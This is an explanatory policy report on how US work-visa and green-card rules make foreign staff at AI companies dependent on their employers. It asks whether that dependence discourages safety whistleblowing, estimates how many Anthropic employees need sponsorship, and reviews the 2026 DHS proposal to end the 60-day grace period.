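# Work visas and the cost of speaking out at AI companies

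## How does a work visa tie someone to an employer?

Suppose a safety engineer at an AI company in San Francisco finds that a test her team relies on misses a dangerous behaviour in a model due for release. Her manager wants to keep the release date. She could take the matter to senior staff, write to a regulator or talk to a journalist, but she might lose her job for any of these. The engineer comes from India and works in the United States on an H-1B, the main temporary status for graduates in specialised jobs. Unlike an American colleague fired for the same thing, she would have only weeks to find a new employer willing to sponsor her, or she and her family would have to leave the country.

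Most of the leading AI companies are American, so US immigration law sets the terms for much of their foreign staff. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis from two non-profit groups, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) wrote that many of the people who might report safety violations at these companies hold temporary immigration statuses of this kind. Staff often see a problem before regulators or customers can, so a rule that keeps them quiet has effects well beyond their careers.

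### Visa, status and petition

A visa is only an entry document. According to the State Department's *What the Visa Expiration Date Means*, it lets the holder travel to a US airport or border crossing and ask to come in. An immigration officer there decides whether to admit the person, and for how long. The officer grants status, which guidance from Washington University in St. Louis describes as a legal condition that the holder must maintain throughout the stay. A visa and status can end at different times. If an engineer's visa expires while she is working in the US, it makes no difference until she next travels abroad. But if her status ends, the visa gives her no right to remain, even if it is valid for another two years.

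An H-1B worker's status begins with the employer, known as the sponsor. The federal regulation on temporary workers, reproduced in *8 CFR 214.2(h)* by the educators' association NAFSA, requires the employer to file a petition before the worker can apply for a visa or seek admission. The Labor Department must first certify the employer's declaration about pay and conditions. The employer then files the petition, which names the worker and describes the job, with U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides most immigration cases inside the country. According to Duke University's *Required Activities for Maintaining Status*, an H-1B worker may work only for the employer that petitioned, and only in the work that the petition describes. Even a transfer to the same company's office in another part of the country usually requires an amended petition.

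The government admitted the engineer to do one job for one company. Once that job ends, she has a grace period of up to 60 days, after which she no longer meets the terms of her stay. Her husband and children hold H-4 status, which lasts only while hers does. An ordinary dismissal has these effects even if the company doesn't intend them.

### The positions an AI worker may be in

H-1B is one of several possibilities, and they differ a good deal in how tightly they hold.

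| Position | Who files | How long it lasts | Changing employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM OPT | The graduate, on a university official's recommendation | 12 months of ordinary OPT, then 24 more | Allowed if the job fits the degree and the new employer signs a training plan |
| H-1B | The employer | Up to 3 years at a time, normally 6 in all | New employer petitions; work may start on filing |
| O-1 | The employer or a US agent | Up to 3 years, then extensions, with no overall limit | New employer petitions; work starts on approval |
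| L-1 | A multinational moving its own staff | 5 years for specialists, 7 for managers and executives | Not possible outside the corporate group |
| TN | The worker, with an employer's letter, or the employer | Up to 3 years, renewable | New employer supports a new application; work starts on approval |
| Permanent resident | Nobody, once the government has granted it | Indefinitely | Free to work for anyone or no one |

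Many foreign researchers start on OPT, short for Optional Practical Training, which is permission to work in one's field on a student visa. McKenzie (2026), in *USCIS Green Card Memo Creates Uncertainty*, cited an analysis of foreign physics and astronomy PhDs who stayed in the country. Most went into OPT, and far fewer quickly obtained an H-1B or a green card. No employer petitions for OPT. Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) sets out the procedure: a school official recommends the student, who then applies to USCIS for work authorisation. The graduate can therefore move fairly freely, but the permission runs out after three years at most, and an employer that may file an H-1B petition before then has something the graduate badly wants. (The Department of Homeland Security proposed heavy fees for OPT in October 2026.)

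The H-1B's six-year limit counts time at every employer. According to Dartmouth's *About H-1B Visas*, an annual cap limits new petitions from private companies but not from universities. A worker already counted against the cap can move between AI companies without being counted again, but a postdoctoral researcher who leaves a university for an AI company is usually subject to the cap.

O-1 status is for people of extraordinary ability, and some AI researchers qualify. They may well have more job offers than the average H-1B holder, but the law makes each move slower because they must wait for approval before starting. L-1 status ties workers to their employer most tightly. A company can use it to bring an engineer from its London office to California, but she needs a different status to join a competitor. TN status is open only to Canadians and Mexicans in listed professions. Unlike H-1B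 status, it requires the holder to intend to leave eventually, which makes it awkward to combine with an application for permanent residence.

### The steps to a green card

A green card (US permanent residence) ends the dependence. Getting one through a job usually takes four steps, and the worker controls only the last filing.

An employer-sponsored green card begins with PERM, a certification from the Labor Department. According to Reuters reporters in KSL's *The skilled foreign tech workers' green card program under attack from Trump*, the employer has to start the process, and the department must certify that too few qualified US workers are available for the job and that hiring the foreign worker will not harm the pay and conditions of similar American employees. BAL (2025), an immigration law firm, reported that the department's review took an average of 489 days in January 2025. The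 law doesn't require a company to start PERM, so the company can offer it as a reward or put it off for another year. The government can also stop a company from using PERM, as it did with Microsoft and several IT firms in October 2026.

The employer then files the immigrant petition, form I-140, and USCIS decides whether the worker fits the category claimed. EB-1 is for people at the top of their field, established researchers and multinational managers. EB-2 is mainly for people with advanced degrees, and EB-3 is for other professionals and skilled workers. EB-1 cases don't require PERM, although most still need an employer to file.

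Two routes, EB-1A for extraordinary ability and the national interest waiver within EB-2, let a worker file her own I-140, so no company can withdraw it. A researcher with many cited papers has a fair chance at one of these, but an engineer whose best work is confidential probably has less evidence to submit. A worker who self-petitions still needs some temporary status while she waits, and she waits in the same line as everyone else in her category.

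That line is the third step, and neither the worker nor the company can control it. The State Department's *Visa Bulletin* (2026) for September put the worldwide limit on employment-based green cards at 186,317 for the fiscal year, which covers spouses and children as well as workers. Each of the three main categories gets 28.6% of that, or about 53,300. The law also limits each country to 7% of the combined family and employment total. When a country's demand exceeds its limit, the department spreads the country's visas across the categories in proportion. For EB-2 this works out at roughly 3,700 a year, whatever the country's size, plus any visas other countries leave unused. India and China have far more skilled applicants than their shares can cover, so people born there wait longest. The limit depends on country of birth, so the engineer would not get into a shorter line by becoming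 a Canadian citizen.

An applicant's place in line depends on her priority date, normally the day her employer filed for PERM. Each month the State Department publishes cutoff dates, and only people with earlier priority dates can receive a green card. The November cutoff dates below come from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Green Card Bulletin* (2026) reported that the dates for all employment categories stayed the same in December.

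| Category | Most countries | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | No wait | 1 August 2023 | 1 February 2023 |
| EB-2 | 1 April 2025 | 1 October 2021 | 1 November 2013 |
| EB-3 | 15 June 2024 | 22 January 2022 | 22 January 2014 |

An Indian in the EB-2 category who reaches the front of the green card line in December 2026 has waited more than thirteen years. Someone joining now could have a shorter or longer wait, depending on how many people are ahead of her. The cutoff date can also move backwards, as it did by ten months for Indians in EB-2 in June 2026, according to NoticeWatch. In September, the State Department authorised no EB-2 green cards for them.

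Thirteen years is much longer than the six that H-1B normally allows. According to the University of Hawaii's *Maintaining H-1B Compliance*, an employer can extend a worker's H-1B past the sixth year if at least 365 days have passed since the filing of a PERM application or an I-140, or if she has an approved I-140 and is waiting only for her turn in the green card queue. She may then depend on her employer for both the H-1B petition and the green card case that makes further extensions possible.

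Once her date comes up, the engineer can apply for the green card herself. If she is in the United States, she can file form I-485 for adjustment of status, which USCIS decides. Otherwise, she interviews at a consulate abroad. While her I-485 is pending, she can get a work permit valid for almost any employer, so filing matters even if approval is years away. USCIS sometimes lets people file before a green card is available, as it did for employment cases in November 2026. A USCIS memo of May 2026 put adjustment of status in doubt by reserving it for "extraordinary circumstances", but *Trump admin walks back green card memo as Asian backlogs loom* (Samson, 2026) reported that the administration soon played the memo down.

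### What portability allows

The law gives sponsored workers some freedom to change employer without losing their status or their place in the green card line. This is called portability, and it takes two forms.

H-1B portability lets a worker change employers quickly, but only if she can find another one to sponsor her. Under the regulation, which NAFSA reproduces, she may start the new job as soon as the new employer files a non-frivolous petition. She must have entered lawfully, must not have worked without permission since, and must still be within her authorised stay when the petition is filed. She can also use the rule during the grace period after a job ends, according to a government explanation quoted by Temple University. Her permission to work under the rule stops when USCIS decides the petition, so a refusal can leave her without either job.

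The other form protects progress towards the green card, and how much it protects depends on the stage she has reached.

A worker who leaves before USCIS approves her I-140 generally loses her place in the line, because the next employer must start PERM again and she gets a new priority date. If she leaves after approval, she keeps her priority date, but the new employer must still repeat both PERM and the I-140. Once the approval is 180 days old, USCIS will not revoke it merely because the former employer withdraws the petition, according to the law firm Fredrikson's summary of the guidance. If the employer withdraws earlier, the approval is revoked and can no longer support H-1B extensions past the sixth year, though she normally keeps her priority date. She is most secure once her adjustment application has been pending for 180 days, because she can then take a job in the same or a similar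 occupation without a new PERM. Many of these protections date from a regulation that USCIS (2016) published to help workers waiting in the line accept promotions and change employers.

A visa holder's dependence on an employer does not simply increase over time. A Chinese researcher whose company filed for PERM six months ago may lose more progress toward a green card by leaving her job than an Indian colleague who has had an approved I-140 since 2016. But he probably has a mortgage and children in school, and if he lost his job today, he would still need a new sponsor next month.

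### Speaking out, and the punishment for it

Retaliation is action an employer takes to punish a worker for raising a concern or reporting wrongdoing, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or blacklisting. If the employer sponsors the worker's visa, it could also decline to renew her H-1B, withdraw her I-140 or neglect her PERM application, and each of these can look like an ordinary business decision.

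A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which a law forbids retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on what it concerns and who receives it, and "speaking out" covers several acts that the law treats differently. The engineer might object internally, telling her manager or the company's safety board that the test is inadequate. She might report to a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. She might make a public statement, in a newspaper or online. Gitau and colleagues pointed out that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress when they wrote, covered internal reports and reports to officials but did not mention public statements. She might also join other employees in collective organising, through a union, a petition or a walkout, often over pay and conditions but sometimes over what the company builds.

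Objecting internally also carries different risks from speaking publicly. Internal objections are part of a safety engineer's job, and she may make a dozen in a year without anyone minding, whereas a single newspaper interview is hard to take back. Evidence that visa holders avoid unions is therefore of little use in predicting whether they will criticise a test result in a meeting.

A chilling effect is silence caused by fear of consequences, even where nobody has suffered any. This makes it hard to observe. A company that has never retaliated against a visa holder may be tolerant, or it may be that no visa holder there has ever dared to speak out.

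### One claim or two?

Gitau and colleagues briefly make the usual argument. An employee who knows she could lose her job over a disclosure also knows she could lose her right to stay, and this, they write, "creates a chilling effect". They infer this from how the law works and don't measure what employees do. They are claiming both that dependence on a sponsor makes dismissal more harmful to the employee and that the prospect of greater harm deters dissent.

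Let *p* be the chance that an engineer on a work visa is fired for speaking out, *L* what she would lose if she were fired, and *B* the value she places on speaking. On a simple view, she speaks when *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. The claim that a visa gives her more to lose is about *L* alone. It could be false for a well-known researcher who has five companies ready to sponsor him and an adjustment-of-status application already on file. The claim that a visa keeps her quiet also depends on *p* and *B*, so it can be false even when the first claim is true. If she thinks nobody gets fired for raising concerns in a meeting, *p* is close to zero and even a very large *L* will not stop her. If she believes the company's model could kill people, *B* may outweigh anything the company can do to her.

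The two claims need different evidence. Immigration law can establish part of the first, but the rest depends on what happens to people after dismissal, especially how quickly they find another sponsor. Testing the second requires comparing behaviour, either between visa holders and citizens in similar jobs or in the same people before and after they get green cards. The comparison with citizens is weaker because visa holders may be younger, newer to the company or in different roles, any of which could make them complain less regardless of immigration status.

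## How many people at AI companies depend on an employer for the right to stay?

Only the companies know how many of their staff need a sponsor. Each could count them, because US employers must check every new hire's right to work, but AI companies don't generally publish the number. Gitau and colleagues put H-1B first among the temporary statuses at these companies but gave no figures. A rough calculation from public records puts the share at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between 1% and 20% of staff, with a higher share among researchers. Much larger numbers circulate, but they usually measure something else.

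### Four groups that people confuse

A researcher born in Shanghai might take her first degree there, come to California for a doctorate, join an AI company on an H-1B and get a green card in 2022. She stopped depending on a sponsor that year, but she will always be foreign-born and foreign-educated, and she will remain a non-citizen until she naturalises, usually at least five years after getting the green card. A colleague born in Mumbai might have taken his first degree at Berkeley and now work on STEM OPT. A study that classifies people by the country of their first degree would count him as American, although he will probably need a sponsor within three years.

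Dependent workers are the group that matters for the question of who can risk speaking out. They would have to find another employer or leave the country soon after losing a job. They are the smallest of the four groups at most companies, and the hardest to count.

Figures for all foreign workers are only a rough guide to how many depend on an employer for the right to stay. BCG (2025), a consultancy, counted about 488,000 AI workers in the United States and estimated that foreign workers hold nearly 40% of the jobs at leading tech companies. That share is best treated as an upper limit on the share who depend on an employer, since many foreign workers have had green cards for years. BCG also found a net inflow of 32,000 foreign AI workers over three years, about 7% of the 488,000. Few of these recent arrivals can have a green card yet, but many people who came earlier are still waiting for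 one.

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving its most advanced models to any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees. An order like that can also cover people who need no sponsor, so even a published count of the affected staff would not have shown how many depended on the company for the right to stay.

### Where top researchers took their first degree

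The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a think tank that sampled researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It used the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough stand-in for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 31% of those working at US institutions in the 2019 sample had taken that degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports that the combined share with American or Chinese degrees rose from 58% to 75% by 2022. EA Crux Project's reference page *AI Talent Concentration* splits the 75% into 37% American and 38% Chinese. On these figures, about 63% of top researchers at US institutions took their first degree abroad.

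These numbers are often mislabeled. EA Crux Project calls the two groups "US-born" and "Chinese-born", though the study didn't collect data on birthplace. MacroPolo (2020) itself described the 53% of its worldwide sample who worked outside the country of their first degree as "immigrants or foreign nationals", which would include an American who studied in Toronto and then went home. Some sources, including ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, give China's share as 47%, but that is its share of top researchers worldwide, many of whom work in China.

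Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions: 41 at companies, 40 as professors, and six finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. This is good evidence that they stayed, but we can infer little from it about their current immigration status. The November cutoff date for Chinese applicants in EB-1 was August 2023. Anyone in the sample who entered that line within three and a half years of the conference could have a green card by now, and many of the 87 probably do.

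CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 91% of Chinese students who completed AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later, though its data ended in 2018. Since OPT lasts three years at most, nearly all of them must have moved to some other status in that time, usually with an employer's help. So most Chinese researchers who stay probably depend on a sponsor at some point in their careers. Studies of degrees and careers can't show how many do at any one time.

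### What the companies file

Federal records come closer to an answer because two agencies keep them by employer. The Labor Department has labor condition applications, in which employers make declarations about pay and working conditions before filing H-1B petitions. USCIS has the petitions themselves.

Business Today (2026), citing a Business Insider review of seven companies, reported how many applications the department certified in the second quarter of fiscal 2026 (January to March). Anthropic had 59, up from 10 a year earlier, and OpenAI had 63, up from 20. Nvidia, a far larger company, went from 641 to 765. The numbers fell by 3% at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 30% at Amazon and 64% at Google, which was laying off staff. The review did not cover xAI. Quarterly figures also fluctuate. EMARKETER's *H-1B visa slowdown leaves tech competing for scarcer AI hires* reports that Meta's filings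 had dropped by roughly half in the previous quarter.

Ellis' *OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a vendor's page built on Labor Department records, lists 28 applications for OpenAI in 2023, 96 in 2024 and 165 in 2025. National demand fell, however. Fortune (2026) reported that USCIS received 211,600 entries for the fiscal 2027 H-1B allocation, down from 343,981 the year before.

It is tempting to read these numbers as a headcount, but they can be wrong in both directions.

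Filing counts overstate the number of people because one worker can generate several filings. An engineer who joins on an H-1B, moves to an office in another city and then renews may account for three applications and three approvals. A company may also get an application certified and never make the hire. Tilo (2026) reported that two-thirds of Microsoft's H-1B approvals went to existing staff, so counting every approval as a new arrival would overstate arrivals by a factor of three.

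The records also leave people out. An H-1B approval can last three years, so someone approved in 2024 may not appear in the records for 2025 or 2026. Google's 64% fall therefore doesn't mean its dependent workforce shrank nearly that much. Ellis' *Openai, INC* notes that labor condition applications cover H-1B and two similar statuses, E-3 for Australians and H-1B1 for Chileans and Singaporeans. They don't cover O-1, L-1 or TN workers, or graduates on OPT. Contractors' staff appear under the contractor's name, if at all.

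The filings are a poor guide to the number of AI staff at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies sponsor engineers of every kind, and the totals don't separate someone training a frontier model from someone maintaining a payroll system. The filings are more useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, where nearly everyone works on AI in some sense.

### An estimate for Anthropic

The number is easiest to estimate for Anthropic, which had to disclose its headcount before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites the company's registration filing, which lists roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports from USCIS data that the agency approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries for the company between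 fiscal year 2021 and fiscal year 2026, which ended on the date of the later headcount.

Dividing one by the other gives 4%. To turn that into a range, one has to guess at what the 219 includes and omits.

| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People behind the 219 approvals | 73: two-thirds are repeat approvals, as at Microsoft | 219: all different people, all still employed and without green cards |
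| H-1B workers whose petitions are pending | None | 59: one quarter's certified applications |
| Staff on O-1, L-1, TN, OPT and similar | None | 556: two for every H-1B worker |
| Total dependent staff | 73 | 834 |
| Staff to compare them with | 5,300: everyone | 4,240: the 80% assumed to work in the United States |
| Dependent share | 1.4% | 20% |

The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because Anthropic is much younger than Microsoft, so it has had less time to renew anyone's H-1B, and it very likely employs someone on an O-1 or OPT. But the estimate helps avoid the easy mistake of assuming that everyone the government has ever approved is still at the company and still waiting.

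The high estimate allows for pending petitions because an H-1B worker who changes employer can start as soon as the new employer files a petition. But it depends mainly on a guess, with no direct evidence, that there are two people in other statuses for every H-1B worker. The high estimate would be 13% if there were one such person per H-1B worker and 26% if there were three. Counting the O-1 holders and OPT graduates at a single AI company would narrow the range more than any refinement of the H-1B data.

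A company-wide average may also mislead, because sponsored workers are probably concentrated in technical jobs and Anthropic also employs lawyers, salespeople and recruiters. If technical staff were half the workforce and included everyone with one of these statuses, the range for them would be about 3% to 39%. The top of that range is close to BCG's figure for foreign workers at leading tech companies, which is some reason to doubt that the true share is higher.

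### The claim about O-1s at OpenAI

In May 2026 a claim spread on social media that up to half of OpenAI's researchers hold O-1 visas. The figure's origin is unclear, and nobody appears to have published a count supporting it. The claim can't be checked against OpenAI's labor condition applications, because they don't cover O-1 visas.

The "up to half" claim doesn't belong in an estimate until somebody produces the data, since it would also be true if the real share were 5%. A high number is possible, because many of the company's researchers have the publications and awards that an O-1 requires, and O-1s have no annual cap, so a company can use them for people who lose the H-1B lottery. But these facts don't show that a high number is likely.

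### Who is most exposed

Recent graduates are the clearest case of dependence on an employer. According to BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*, a summary of the BCG report, foreign nationals make up 55% of US computer science and mathematics PhDs, and 74% of those come from China or India. People from those two countries therefore make up about 41% of all the PhDs. Most foreign graduates who stay to work begin on OPT and soon need a sponsor.

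Being early in one's career and being born in India or China each make a worker more likely to depend on an employer, but the effect of birthplace can last longer. In their first year at an AI company, a new French PhD graduate may be just as dependent as her Indian classmate. If both qualify for EB-1, she can apply for a green card as soon as USCIS accepts her case, while he joins a queue with a cutoff date more than three years in the past. In EB-2, his wait could last into middle age.

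Strong work does not guarantee an end to dependence on an employer either. *'A sense of panic'* (Goldman, 2025) describes Mahesh Babu Munjala, an AI expert from India who won a place in the H-1B lottery and was then refused an EB-1A, which requires no employer sponsor.

Fast hiring means more employees are at an early stage of the green card process. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined in the previous 21 months. PERM reviews took about 16 months in early 2025, so few of the newer staff who need PERM can have an approved immigrant petition through the company, though some will have one from an earlier job.

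Ellis lists only five PERM applications from OpenAI from 2023 to 2026, compared with hundreds of labor condition applications. Most of OpenAI's foreign researchers may skip PERM by using EB-1 or petitioning for themselves, in which case its staff are less dependent on the company than the H-1B figures suggest. Or the company may have been slow to start the PERM process, which would make them more dependent than those figures suggest.

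None of this separates safety staff from their colleagues. The filings give a job title, a salary and a place of work, and AI companies favour broad titles. OpenAI's early applications include one for a "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost anyone who writes code. Salaries don't identify a team either. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* reported that research scientists in the company's filings earn between $245,000 and $685,000, a range that may reflect seniority. Safety teams recruit from many of the same doctoral programmes as other research teams, so the share of their staff who depend on an employer for the right to stay may well be similar. A company could check this from its own personnel records.

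## What does a visa holder lose on being fired?

When an AI company fires an engineer it sponsors, she loses her salary at once and, in most cases, her right to stay in the country within 60 days. Her husband and children lose their status when she does, and she may lose years of progress towards a green card. The government has made the 60-day grace period less dependable since 2025, and in September 2026 it proposed to abolish it.

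### The last day and the employer's notice

The 60 days begin the day after the engineer's employment ends. Employment typically ends on the last day for which the company pays wages, according to USCIS guidance reported by the Indian newspaper Udayavani. If the company sends her home on 1 March but keeps her on the payroll until 31 March, she probably has until the end of May instead of the end of April. Lump-sum severance pay is less likely to give her extra time.

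Employers of H-1B and O-1 workers must tell the government immediately when a job ends, according to *DHS Proposes Eliminating Discretionary 60-Day Nonimmigrant Grace Period* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen. H-1B employers also have a financial reason to do so, because under Labor Department rules they owe wages until they notify USCIS, usually by withdrawing the petition. A company that withdraws the engineer's petition in the week it fires her may therefore only want to stop owing her wages. If it dismisses her early, the H-1B and O-1 regulations also require it to pay the reasonable cost of her journey home, but not her family's.

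### Sixty days without pay

The grace period comes from a federal regulation, 8 CFR 214.1(l)(2), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of USCIS, wrote in 2016. It covers workers in H-1B, O-1, L-1, TN and several smaller categories, along with their families. It applies whether they resign or are fired, so an engineer who quits in protest gets the same grace period as one fired for protesting.

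A fired H-1B worker gets a grace period of 60 consecutive days or the rest of her authorised stay, whichever is shorter. She can use it only once in each approved petition period, so she gets a new one when USCIS approves a new employer's petition. But H-1B portability lets her start the new job before approval, and if she loses that job while the petition is pending, she might have no grace period left.

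The grace period doesn't come with permission to work, as the law firm Fennemore pointed out in July 2026. DHS can also shorten the 60 days or refuse them, and Fragomen reported in September 2026 that refusals, once rare, had become more common in recent months.

USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) told laid-off workers not to assume they had to leave the country. The best option is usually a new sponsor. An H-1B holder can start work as soon as a new employer files a petition, even on day 59 of the 60-day grace period. An O-1 holder has the same filing deadline but can't work until the petition is approved. The grace period may be almost useless to an engineer on L-1 status, because no outside employer can take over an L-1. If she has never held an H-1B, she would normally have to be selected in the annual lottery before a private company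 could sponsor her for one.

Without a sponsor, she can apply for a different status, for example as a student or, if her husband has his own H-1B, as his dependant. If her green card date has come up, she can apply for adjustment of status. If she has an approved I-140 but no green card is available yet, she can ask for a one-year work permit based on "compelling circumstances", and DHS has given employer retaliation as an example. Temple University noted in its version of the USCIS advice that some of these options leave her unable to work.

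Otherwise she has to leave. She keeps her unused H-1B time, and an employer can petition for her while she is abroad. But she may need a new visa, which requires a consular interview and a social media check.

The grace period covers her husband and children for as long as it covers her. If he has a work permit based on his H-4 status, it also depends on her status, so the family can lose both incomes. Any children born in the United States are citizens and may stay, but that right is of little use to a young child whose parents have to leave.

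### The limit for recent graduates

Student regulations apply to graduates on STEM OPT, and they limit total unemployment instead of giving a grace period after each job. A graduate may spend 90 days out of work during the first 12 months of OPT, and 150 days across that year and the 24-month extension combined. A graduate who took 80 days to find his first job and later spent 30 days between jobs would have 40 days left if an AI company fired him in his third year.

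He can use those days more easily than an H-1B colleague could, because a new employer only has to sign a training plan. The company that fired him must tell his university within five business days. If he goes over the limit, he violates his status. The September proposal does not cover him, but Fragomen expected a separate rule on student visas to cut the time students get at the end of their stay from 60 days to 30.

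### Deportation notices inside the 60 days

In July 2025, The National Law Review's *Notices to Appear (NTAs) Being Issued to H-1B Visa Holders* (2025) reported that some workers had received a Notice to Appear, the document that opens deportation proceedings, during their 60-day grace period. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Notices to Appear (NTAs) Being Issued to H-1B Visa Holders* (2025) notes that the legal basis may have been USCIS's discretion to cancel the grace period in individual cases. Nobody had reported widespread use of that power since DHS wrote the grace-period rule.

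A former employer can trigger a notice by withdrawing its petition for the worker. Fredrikson described reports from the American Immigration Lawyers Association of this happening even when a new employer had already filed for the worker in time. USCIS has cited a February 2025 memo that widened its authority to issue notices when it denies or revokes a petition. Fredrikson added that immigration judges often dismiss these cases because the workers are still in the country lawfully and are allowed to work. By then, however, a worker may have cancelled trips abroad or had her career disrupted.

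These reports come from lawyers and aren't backed by a count of cases, and the risk to any one worker may be small. But it falls on people who followed the rules, including some who had already found another job. Even an engineer who is confident that competitors would hire her can't rule it out when deciding whether to speak out.

### The switch to visitor status

A worker who needed longer than 60 days used to have a fairly safe way to get more time. She could file form I-539 before the grace period ended to request visitor status (B-1 or B-2). She could stay while USCIS considered the form, go to interviews, and return to H-1B status once an employer filed for her. USCIS had published advice that visitors could look for a job but could not work.

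USCIS archived that advice in 2026. The law firm Duane Morris' *The B-2 Bridge Is Collapsing* (2026) dates the change to 31 March, as does another firm, Greenberg Traurig, while Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS archives website regarding options for nonimmigrant workers following termination of employment* (2026) dates it to 30 May. Officers have since taken the position that an open-ended job search is inconsistent with a temporary visit for pleasure, and have questioned requests for the full 180 days. Lawyers have seen more demands for evidence, warnings of denial and denials since early 2026, although USCIS still approves some applications. Neither Congress nor DHS changed the law on visitors.

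The engineer risks receiving a refusal after her 60 days are over. Greenberg Traurig explained that she could then be out of status and begin to accumulate unlawful presence. If she leaves after more than 180 days of unlawful presence, the law generally bars her from returning for three years, or for ten years if she has accumulated a year or more.

Finding a new job can count against a fired worker who has applied for visitor status. According to Greenberg Traurig, USCIS has in some cases cited the new employer's H-1B petition as evidence that the worker misrepresented her intentions in that application. A formal finding of wilful misrepresentation can bar a person from the country for life. Fennemore saw similar practical risks in switching to H-4 status while still looking for H-1B work.

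The University of Washington told its international students that since 5 August 2026 immigration officers have had more freedom to deny these applications without first asking for missing evidence. Someone who has just lost her job and has a few weeks to file is more likely than most applicants to leave something out.

### The proposal to abolish the grace period

On 11 September 2026, DHS proposed deleting the paragraph that creates the grace period. The change would affect everyone the grace period now covers: H-1B, H-1B1, O-1, L-1, TN and E workers and their families. Manifest Law (2026), an immigration law firm, described this as a return to the standard before 2017, when the government generally considered workers out of status the day after their jobs ended.

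Workers would keep the separate 10-day periods around the start and end of an approved stay, but these seldom help someone whose job ends in the middle. A worker could still apply to extend or change her status, but only while in status. Fragomen noted that USCIS would also keep its separate discretion to forgive a lapse in status. She would then have to rely on an officer's goodwill after the lapse, whereas under the current rule she can usually plan around a date.

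DHS gave two reasons in the official abstract, which NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) reproduces. It wants to restore a direct link between a person's status and the job that justified it, and to reduce its workload. The department counted more than 1.9 million petitions and applications from October 2017 to 20 May 2026, or about 220,000 a year, in which officers may have had to consider whether the grace period applied. Officers often struggle to establish when a job ended, and sometimes have only payroll records as evidence.

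The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked DHS to withdraw the proposal or adopt something narrower. Shen (2026), writing for the Chamber, objected that the 1.9 million filings are only those officers might have had to screen. DHS didn't estimate how many needed more than a first look or how much time the proposal would save. Shen also pointed out that DHS created the grace period under the same section of the immigration statute it now cites for ending it. That section lets DHS set the conditions of a worker's stay and doesn't require anyone to leave the day a job ends.

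Shen also argued that the proposal would create work. Laid-off workers would rush to file for visitor status, often without proper documents, and their next employers' petitions would have to wait for those applications. Other workers would need new visas from consulates that are already short of staff, and some cases would end up in immigration court. This seems right. The saving is also doubtful because an officer handling a new petition would still have to check the same payroll records to find out whether the worker's last job had ended before the filing, which would decide whether the worker was in status.

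DHS figures suggest that few people use the grace period to change jobs. Prokerala's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026) gives the department's estimate that 65,752 foreign workers a year lost or changed jobs between fiscal 2021 and 2025. New employers filed petitions within the grace period for about 3,795 of them, or 6%. The total comes from revoked petitions and includes people who resigned after arranging their next job and so had no gap to cover, which means the 6% is not the share of dismissed workers who find another sponsor.

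Abolishing the grace period would make little difference to an engineer who plans to resign, because her new employer can file before she gives notice. It would matter a great deal to an engineer dismissed without warning, who has no time to arrange this. Someone who criticises her employer has reason to fear that kind of dismissal.

*Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimates the cost of ending the grace period. In its first illustration, the 5,178 workers DHS counted in fiscal 2025 each lose two months' pay. At a median wage of $131,000, that comes to $113 million a year. CCIA's central estimate of the total cost is $264 million, including $27 million in spouses' lost earnings, compared with less than $1 million in savings for USCIS.

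CCIA's members employ many of these workers, and it assumes in its scenarios that the change would affect everyone in the department's count, though some would probably find a way round it. But the conclusion holds under much milder assumptions. On CCIA's figures, if 273 workers each lost one extra month's pay, that would cancel out the $3 million a year that USCIS would save by spending ten minutes less on every relevant filing. These sums leave out problems that workers might keep quiet about because they had more to lose.

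The public had posted 31,383 comments by the night of 10 November, when the comment period closed. The count doesn't show how many supported the proposal. DHS must review the comments before issuing a final rule. It had not published one by early December 2026, so the current grace period still applies. Jeff Joseph, a lawyer at Manifest Law, noted that the 2016 rule took effect about twelve and a half months after it was proposed. At that pace, the grace period would end in late September 2027, although a lawsuit could delay this.

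Manifest Law found no indication of what would happen to people already in their 60 days when a final rule took effect. The DHS proposal also doesn't specify when employment ends for a worker who has stopped work but is still on the payroll. A company could give a dismissed engineer two months to find a new sponsor by keeping her on paid leave, but only if the final rule counted from her last day of pay rather than her last day of work.

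### What survives of a green card application

Being fired does less damage to a green card application that is further along. The table shows how the portability rules apply to an engineer whose company has just fired her.

| Stage on the day she is fired | What survives | Does it let her stay? |
|---|---|---|
| PERM pending or certified | Nothing that another employer can use | No |
| I-140 pending | Her priority date, if USCIS goes on to approve the petition; nothing if the company withdraws it first | No |
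| I-140 approved less than 180 days ago | Normally her priority date; the approval too, unless the company withdraws the petition | Not by itself |
| I-140 approved at least 180 days ago | Her priority date and the approval | Not by itself |
| I-485 pending for less than 180 days | The application, though it may fail if the company withdraws its support | Yes, while it is pending |
| I-485 pending for at least 180 days | The whole case, if she has a job offer in the same or a similar occupation | Yes |
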